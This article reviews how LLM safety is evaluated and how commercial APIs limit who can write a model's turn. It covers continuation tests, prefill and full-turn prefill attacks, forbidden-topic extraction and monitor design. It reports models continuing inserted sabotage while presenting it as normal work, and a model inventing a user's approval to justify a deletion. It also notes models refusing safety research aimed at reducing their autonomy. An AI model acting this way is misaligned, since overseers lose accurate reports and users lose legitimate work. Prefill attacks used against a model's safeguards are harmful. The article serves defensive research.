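In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with an earlier model, without selecting for failures. They remove identifying details, keep each conversation up to a chosen point and regenerate the next response. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, from August 2025 to March 2026, using only those of ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used to improve models.

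Replaying real conversations with a new model can estimate how often a problem would occur in ordinary use, which a test that starts from misconduct cannot. It can also cover requests that no test designer would think of, and the conversations don't look like tests. But it can miss rare problems. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses would appear about 13 times in 1.3 million, and one that occurs once in ten million would probably not appear at all. The earlier assistant turns come from a different model, so the new model may behave differently after them than after its own. Replaying a single response also can't show how the conversation would have continued, because the user's next message was a reply to the old response.

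Few outsiders have access to such data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations could replace it.

### What continuing or stopping can mean

Each outcome of a continuation test has at least two explanations.

| Outcome | Explanation in the model's dispositions | Explanation in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The model continues | It is disposed to this misconduct and might also start it | It follows its context, as it would follow other text |
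| The model stops | It rejects the misconduct, whoever began it | It recognises the insertion or the test, and might otherwise have continued |

An evaluator could distinguish between the explanations in the top row by inserting a harmless but pointless habit, such as an odd way of naming files, into otherwise identical transcripts. A model that continues the habit as often as the sabotage may just be following its context. If it drops the habit but continues the sabotage, a disposition to sabotage is more likely. The evaluator could also attribute the inserted actions to a colleague, since models sometimes judge an action more leniently when it appears to be their own.

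The mismatches between Mythos Preview's reasoning and its output are some evidence against simple context-following. If the model were only copying what came before, there would be no obvious reason for it to present its work differently from how it reasoned about it. However, the inserted text may have been covert, in which case concealment would also continue the pattern. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rarely showed the mismatch when they continued, so the inserted text alone evidently doesn't produce it in every model.

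For the bottom row, evaluators need to know how often the model recognises the insertion. If d is the share of trials in which it does, the overall continuation rate is

c = d × c₁ + (1 − d) × c₀

where c₁ is the rate when the model recognises the insertion and c₀ the rate when it doesn't. Suppose that a model continues in 3 percent of trials overall and never when it recognises the insertion. If it recognises half of the insertions, it continues in 6 percent of the others. If it recognises nine out of ten, it continues in 30 percent of the others. The same reassuring 3 percent could therefore come from very different models.

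Measuring d is difficult because there may be no false-alarm rate to compare with a figure such as the 88 percent of misconduct transcripts that Opus 4.5 disowned. Wang and colleagues found that the result also depends on how the question is worded. G. and Lindsey told the model that there was a 50 percent chance of inserted text and suggested signs to look for, such as an abrupt change of style. Stating the odds means the model doesn't have to guess how common insertions are, but a warning given before the model answers may change its answer. It is safer to let the model finish its continuation and then ask the question in a separate copy of the conversation. Even then, the answer may reflect a comparison that the model makes only when asked, so d measures what the model could recognise and perhaps not what influenced its conduct.

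Evaluators can also try to lower d. In the experiments on trivial preferences, matching the inserted text to the model's usual style made Claude models miss nearly all insertions. Starting from the model's own transcripts should work even better because the text is then on-policy, but this requires the model to have misbehaved at least once. If a model stops just as often with matched text as with obviously foreign text, it probably isn't stopping because it recognises a foreign style. It could still recognise that it is being tested. Mythos Preview rarely mentioned this possibility in the continuation test, but when asked to distinguish real use from ordinary tasks reproduced by the same software, it was right 74 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 mentioned a test even less often and was right 80 percent of the time.

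In a continuation test, a model might also stop the sabotage only because it refuses the whole task. The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research in Souly and colleagues' scenarios, especially when the research aimed to reduce a model's autonomy or self-preservation. The natural control is to run the same transcript without the misconduct. Mythos Preview almost never refused these research tasks, so if the older models refused more often, part of its higher continuation rate may come from its greater willingness to do the work.

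### Information that a prefill draws out

Evaluators also use prefills to obtain information that a model withholds. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used them to find which topics a model refuses to discuss. They prefilled the reasoning or the answer with the start of a list of such topics, and the model completed it. They then used each new topic as the starting point for another list.

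The prefill is worded as if a list of forbidden topics exists, so a model might fill the list with topics it would normally discuss. Rager and colleagues therefore tested every entry without the prefill. They had the model write six requests about each topic, gave it those requests, and counted the topic as forbidden only if the model refused at least half the time.

The researchers first tried the method on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published safety training data cover 36 topics. The method found 83 percent of them, while directly asking the model for its forbidden topics found 77 percent with fewer prompts, so the prefill added little on this model. (The paper's summary gives 31 of 36, but the breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the 83 percent.)

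It was more useful on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, where it revealed refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions had missed. It also uncovered a problem in R1-1776, a version that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove this censorship. The full version answered questions on these subjects, but a compressed version, which stored its parameters less precisely, refused ten groups of topics that the full one didn't. Perplexity had evaluated the full version but was serving the compressed one to customers. It had fixed the problem by April 2025.

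Elicited text is stronger evidence when someone can check it. If a prefill gets a model to describe the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and the details match the historical record, the model must have had that information. There is no such record for checking a model's account of its own rules or motives. Claude Opus 4, for example, named paperclips after a prefilled sentence about a hidden goal, but the sentence required some goal to complete it, so the answer may not reveal a real one. Confirmed refusals are better evidence, but only of behaviour. Rager and colleagues point out that their method can't show whether developers trained a refusal deliberately or the model generalised it from other training data.

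### What each monitor can see

A monitor is a person or program that checks a model's work for signs of trouble. The earlier experiments suggest that where a monitor looks matters as much as how well it judges. The table compares what a monitor could find in three places.

| Failure | Request and earlier turns | Reasoning | Answer or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes harmful instructions in its reasoning, then refuses | A harmful request | The instructions | Only a refusal |
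| The model continues sabotage and presents it as normal work | The earlier sabotage, if the monitor reads assistant turns | Possibly the intention | Apparently normal work |
| An inserted hint in the reasoning changes the answer | Nothing unusual | The hint | An explanation that omits it |
| The model invents a user's approval | No approval from the user | Possibly the invention | An apparently authorised action |

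The last failure appeared when Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1. The company found that the model worked around restrictions to complete a user's task in fewer than 0.01 percent of outputs. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user giving it. A monitor that read only the model's action would have taken the quotation as real. To detect the fabrication, it needed the earlier turns and a reliable record of who wrote each one.

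The same record would help with inserted text. A monitor that checks only the user's messages can catch a harmful request that comes with a prefill, because the prefill doesn't change the request, but it would miss sabotage in a fabricated assistant turn when the request is harmless. A monitor that reads the model's activations might detect harm even when the answer contains no refusal, since small models still represented harmful requests as harmful after a prefill. That signal comes from the request, so this monitor would also be of little help when the request is harmless.

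A model's reasoning is the most informative place to look when it reveals something the output hides, as it did for Mythos Preview, but a monitor needs access to it. Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5, so they caution against concluding much from GPT-5 never mentioning that it was being tested.

The reasoning may also become less useful as models change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model's reasoning reflects its later behaviour well, whereas the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes denser reasoning that is harder to interpret. Mythos 5.1 can control what appears in its reasoning more reliably than most earlier models. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, though it doesn't show that the model uses this control to hide anything.

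Even readable reasoning may not reveal the cause of a decision. The DeepSeek model often closed its reasoning block immediately before refusing, but an empty block is a weak sign that a refusal will follow. In a set of 300 responses, half of them refusals, Rager and colleagues found an empty block in 96 percent of the refusals, although only 60 percent of the responses with an empty block were refusals. If the same error rates held where one response in ten was a refusal, only 14 percent of the responses with an empty block would be refusals.

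The researchers then forced an empty reasoning block on 100 harmless requests, and the model refused only three. So the empty block is mostly a sign of refusal and is rarely enough to cause it, at least on harmless topics. They also report that forcing the block made the gap between the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word 3.4 times as large. They interpret this as a push towards refusing, which is right only if "Sorry" already had the higher score. The ratio alone doesn't show whether it did.

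A written reason needs to be tested in the same way as this empty block. If a model cites a safety rule in its reasoning and then refuses, an investigator can resample to check whether the refusal depends on the sentence citing the rule. Resampling is too slow to run on every response, so a monitor will usually have to treat stated reasons as unconfirmed leads.

Automated monitors also need examples of real misconduct. Souly and colleagues had trouble tuning their judge because they had no confirmed sabotage for it to recognise. Continuation tests can supply such examples, but a monitor tuned only on inserted misconduct may learn to detect the insertion's style and miss sabotage in the model's own words. Developers should also test the monitor on genuine failures, however few they have. They should check whether it grades its own model family more leniently, because Mythos 5.1 was slightly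 more lenient towards transcripts when told that Claude had written them.

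## How deployed APIs limit who can write the model's turn

A model behind a commercial API runs on its provider's computers, so the client (the software that sends the request) can insert text into the model's turn only where the provider allows it. The table compares five designs.

| Design | What the provider enforces | What the client can still write |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a prefill | Nothing about authorship | The opening of the answer and all earlier turns |
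| Reject a final assistant message | The request ends with a user message | Complete earlier turns |
| Sign or encrypt reasoning | Returned reasoning is the model's own | All visible text |
| Bind reasoning to its context | Nothing before the returned reasoning has changed | New turns after it, and histories without reasoning |
| Keep the conversation on the server | Stored turns come from the provider's record | Whatever the provider lets the client add |

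A provider can combine several of these measures. On its newest models, Anthropic rejects prefills, encrypts the model's reasoning, and ties that reasoning to its context. It also offers to store conversations on its servers.

### From recommending prefills to rejecting them

Anthropic used to encourage prefilling, and told developers in its old guide that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve Claude's performance" in some cases. In the main example, the prompt was a question about the model's favorite color, and the prefilled answer ended with "it would be green because". Like the inserted "54, because", this makes the model give a reason for a choice it didn't make. Anthropic also suggested starting an answer with a character's name in brackets to keep the model in a role.

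Even then, Anthropic did not let developers combine prefilling with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which rejects prefills in either mode. A request that ends with an assistant message now fails with an error stating that the conversation must end with a user message. The same rule applies to all later Claude models. The model therefore samples the first token of its answer itself and can refuse from the first word, where safety training has the most influence.

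Anthropic has not clearly stated why it made the change. In its current prompting guide, it says only that developers no longer need prefills for most uses, because newer models follow instructions well enough. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic calls prefilling unfinished answers "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models", but it gives no figures and doesn't say that misuse led to the change. Misuse still seems the likelier motive, since removing a feature only because it was unnecessary would break working software for little benefit.

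### Replacing forced words with instructions

The prompting guide suggests a replacement for each common use of prefills. To get a particular format, developers can use structured outputs, which constrain the answer to that format. To avoid an introduction, they can ask the model not to write one, then delete any that still appears. To resume an interrupted reply, they can quote its last words in a user message and ask the model to continue.

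Apart from structured outputs, most of these replacements turn forced words into instructions. *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, by ProAndMax, describes a small library that automatically removes the prefill from the request and adds an instruction on how to begin to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model.

This difference matters for safety because a model can still decline an instruction, as models nearly always did in Li and colleagues' control experiment. That experiment put the instruction in the user's message. A model may give more weight to the system prompt, but it can decline instructions there too. An instruction can therefore keep much of the control over format while leaving the model able to refuse.

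Agno, a framework for building AI agents, uses a different workaround. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), the framework adds a user message whenever a conversation ends with an assistant turn. The model then starts a new turn instead of continuing the previous one.

Structured outputs still restrict what the model can write, which may suppress refusals, as forced multiple-choice answers did in work by Epifantsev and colleagues. For classification, Anthropic's suggested replacement is similar, since the model picks from a fixed list of labels. It is unclear whether current Claude models are similarly affected, but a developer who wants the model to be able to decline should include a label for declining.

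### Other ways to control how a turn begins

A client can also influence the start of a turn without writing any of it, for example by forcing the model to call a tool such as a search function. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to Claude's reasoning in the API, explains that the response then starts with the tool call and contains no reasoning block. Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject forced tool calls. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, explains that a forced call makes the model skip its reasoning and fit its working into the details of the call.

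Another way is to switch reasoning off. Several Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, no longer allow this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol similarly reject requests that set reasoning effort to "none". A Claude model may still answer an easy question without reasoning first, but the client no longer controls whether it does.

Together with the ban on prefills, these rules prevent the attack that was most effective against GPT-OSS 120B, in which Struppek and colleagues bypassed the model's reasoning and prefilled its answer. Neither company presents the rules as a defence against that attack. The benefit of the rules also depends on how a model uses its reasoning.

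### Signed and encrypted reasoning

If a client could rewrite the model's reasoning between turns, a ban on prefilled answers would leave a large gap. Anthropic prevents this with what it calls thinking blocks, which work as follows:

1. The model reasons, and the server encrypts the full text.
2. The client receives a block with the encrypted text in a field called the signature. The block may also contain a readable summary, written by a different model.
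3. On the next request, the client sends the block back unchanged.
4. The server checks that Claude produced the block, decrypts the original reasoning and puts it back into the model's context.

The summary is never part of the model's input. If the client asked for blocks without summaries and writes its own text in the empty field, the server ignores that text. The client also cannot rearrange the blocks in the latest assistant message or remove only some of them.

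OpenAI takes a similar approach. The API doesn't return the text of a model's reasoning, but it can return an encrypted version for the client to send back later. Only models from the same family can reuse it. The three GPT-5.6 models, for example, can reuse each other's reasoning but not GPT-5.5's.

Encryption adds a new way for requests to fail. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes an incident on January 23 in which the API rejected thinking blocks because of invalid signatures. While engineers worked on a fix, the company advised customers not to move conversations between its API and Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

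A valid signature shows that Claude wrote the reasoning, but not what Claude was responding to. A client could keep a signed block and change the conversation before it, much as Macar and colleagues removed a misleading hint but kept the reasoning it had influenced.

### Binding reasoning to its context

Anthropic now also checks the context, a feature it calls preserved thinking. When a client sends back a thinking block, the API checks that the system prompt, available tools and all earlier messages are the same as when Claude wrote the block.

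In a conversation with two replies, changing the system prompt invalidates the reasoning in both. Changing the second user message invalidates only the reasoning in the second reply, because the first reply comes before that message, and adding a message at the end invalidates nothing.

By default, the API returns an error when a check fails. Developers can instead have the API drop the invalid blocks and list what it removed in the response. The model then answers without that reasoning and may have to redo some of its work, which can use many more tokens.

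According to its *Preserved thinking* help article, Anthropic introduced the check gradually. It started with new accounts because they had the highest concentration of abuse. The check first applied to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, when they used Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. Older accounts remain exempt on those four models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the check has applied to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since those models launched on November 9.

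The stated purpose is to hinder distillation, which here means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. A user could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Competitors could collect this reasoning through thousands of fake accounts and train their own models on it. Anthropic also warns that such models may gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

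The help article doesn't mention prefill attacks. The check does prevent one kind of insertion, moving genuine reasoning into a different context, but this appears to be a side effect.

Blocks produced with Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 are also tied to the account that produced them. If a different account sends one, the API drops it without an error unless the two accounts are linked. This makes it harder for distillers to move collected transcripts to a new account after a ban. It also protects privacy, because someone who obtains a leaked transcript can't use another account to recover the reasoning inside it.

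### Conversations held on the server

Most of these checks are necessary because the client usually sends the whole conversation with every request. The provider could instead store the conversation and accept only new messages. The stored record would show which turns the model wrote, so a monitor could use it to spot fabricated ones.

OpenAI offers two ways to store the conversation history on its servers. A client can refer to an earlier response by its identifier, and the server adds the new message to the stored history. OpenAI keeps these responses for 30 days by default. The client can also create a conversation object, which has no 30-day limit. In its guide to conversation state, OpenAI describes both as easier ways to manage context, but clients can still send the history themselves.

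A conversation stored on the server may contain assistant turns that the model didn't write. When a client creates a conversation object, it can supply up to 20 starting items, including assistant messages. It can also add items to an existing conversation, as OpenAI's *Create items* describes. In its API reference, OpenAI describes messages with the assistant role as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions".

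A chain of stored responses seems harder to alter. A user in *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that clients can delete old messages from a conversation object but not from such a chain. But the client supplies the input to the chain's first request, which can include assistant messages.

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic introduced a test version of message threads, which keep a conversation on the server. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it is useful for an agent in the middle of a task but not as a long-term record. The stated benefits of threads are smaller requests and faster responses.

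Either company could use its records to label assistant text that came from the client. The label would give the model direct evidence of who wrote a turn, which the markers in a chat template don't provide, and a monitor could use it too. Labels would be more useful than preserved thinking for detecting inserted text, and developers could still supply their own turns. The model might still follow the labeled text, since models often follow insertions that they later flag.

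### What a client can still write

Anthropic's ban applies only to the last message, so a client can still supply complete assistant turns earlier in the conversation. The Opus 4.6 system card uses the term "full-turn prefill attack" for fabricating a history in which the model has already cooperated with misuse. It reports that Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to these attacks, though less so than other models.

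Preserved thinking doesn't prevent a client from fabricating the model's earlier turns. The API checks the context only when a request contains thinking blocks, and a client can send a fabricated history without any. A client can also edit a genuine conversation and send it without its thinking blocks.

Providers have legitimate reasons to allow turns that their models didn't write. An application may switch between companies' models during a conversation, for example when one is unavailable. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide for developers tells clients to add another provider's turn at the end of the conversation, as text and tool calls, which keeps Claude's earlier reasoning valid. Claude then continues after a turn it didn't write, and nothing in this procedure suggests that the API marks the turn as another model's.

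Wang and colleagues' experiment on trivial preferences gives some idea of what the ban on prefills achieves. The ban still allows fabricated earlier turns, which Claude Opus 4.5 detected less often than inserted answer openings but resisted more often, in about 33 percent of trials compared with 19 percent. The higher resistance is consistent with the idea that a new turn gives a model a chance to start again, although the experiment used harmless questions and an older model.

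The distinction between complete and unfinished turns is also less clear for agents. A tool's result arrives in a message with the user's role, but Anthropic treats the whole sequence of tool calls and results as a single assistant turn. So a model that continues after a tool result is partway through its own turn, even though the request ends with a user message. In studies of recovery in agents, a tool result may not give the model the same fresh start as a new question.

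### Costs to developers

The ban on prefills was inconvenient mainly because it was sudden. ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had given no deprecation period, the usual time between announcing a removal and carrying it out. Agno reported silent failures and malformed requests when conversations ended with an assistant turn. Developers face most of these problems only once, and structured outputs are a better way to get valid data than prefilling an opening brace.

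Preserved thinking has a more lasting effect because many applications have good reasons to edit their history. Long conversations eventually fill the model's context, so software replaces older turns with a summary, which is called compaction. If the software sends only the summary and a new user message, the request contains no thinking blocks to check. If it also keeps the last few turns word for word, their reasoning fails the check because the text before it has changed. Anthropic now offers compaction on its own servers that keeps recent turns intact.

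Applications also used to insert short reminders and delete them on the next request. OpenRouter recommends a newer feature for this, which keeps the reminder in the history that the client sends but leaves it out of the model's input after one turn. It generally advises adding to the history and never editing it.

If a web page contains hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, the developer may want to delete them from the conversation. In its developer guide, Anthropic tells clients to also remove every thinking block after the point where the instructions first appeared. This is sensible, since the later reasoning may repeat the instructions or build on them, but the agent also loses any useful work in that reasoning.

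OpenAI also advises clients to preserve the history that produced a piece of reasoning, so developers using either company's models have a reason to keep an unedited record, even where the API doesn't require one.

### Costs to outside research

Researchers have lost more than developers have, because instructions can't replace forced tokens in an experiment. If researchers tell a model to begin with a wrong answer instead of forcing one, they test whether it obeys rather than whether it recovers. Researchers outside Anthropic can no longer use the public API to run Wang and colleagues' tests, which insert the opening of the model's answer, on new Claude models.

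Researchers also can't resample a model's reasoning without special access, because Anthropic's API returns only summaries of the reasoning and doesn't accept partial turns, and OpenAI's API doesn't return reasoning text. They can still send a conversation unchanged and sample the next turn many times.

Other restrictions make results harder to reproduce. Most recent Claude models reject any temperature other than the default, so researchers can't lower it to reduce randomness. If a research group publishes transcripts from Fable 5.2, another group can send the same messages, but the API will drop the reasoning unless the accounts are linked, so the second group's model will work from a different context.

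Researchers can prefill older models that allow it only until those models are retired. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Wang and colleagues tested, accepted prefills, but Anthropic scheduled its retirement from the API for November 30, 2026.

Anthropic can still run these tests. For Opus 4.6, it let its automated auditor keep prefilling unfinished turns because this helped somewhat to get the model to describe itself. The model that scored the transcripts received a note that behaviour after such a prefill was not an opportunity for real misuse. That is reasonable for estimating what API customers could do, but it makes the score depend on the API's rules as well as the model's dispositions.

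Anthropic could give approved outside researchers the same ability. It already limits Mythos 5.2 to organizations that pass a verification program, and the UK AI Security Institute was able to read the full reasoning of the Claude models it tested. Such access would let outsiders check the company's claims about recovery without lifting the public ban. Giving researchers access to encrypted reasoning is harder, because anyone who can read it could also use it for distillation.

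### Why the limits cannot bind open-weight models

All these rules depend on a server that rejects requests that break them. Someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model controls that server and assembles the token sequence themselves, so they can end it mid-answer, rewrite the reasoning or invent the whole conversation. A signature doesn't prevent this, because the user can run the model without checking it.

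A company that hosts open-weight models can restrict its own customers, but those customers can switch to another host or run the model themselves. A downloaded model has only the limits that training built into its weights. These limits have been weak so far. Prefill attacks have nearly always succeeded on several large open models, and an owner can also undo some of that training.

Customers who use OpenAI's reasoning models through the API receive reasoning that they can neither read nor edit. Anyone who downloads OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can do both, and several of the research teams cited earlier inserted text into the models' reasoning this way. Much of the evidence about recovery therefore comes from open-weight models, while the public has fewer and fewer ways to test whether the strongest closed models behave the same way.
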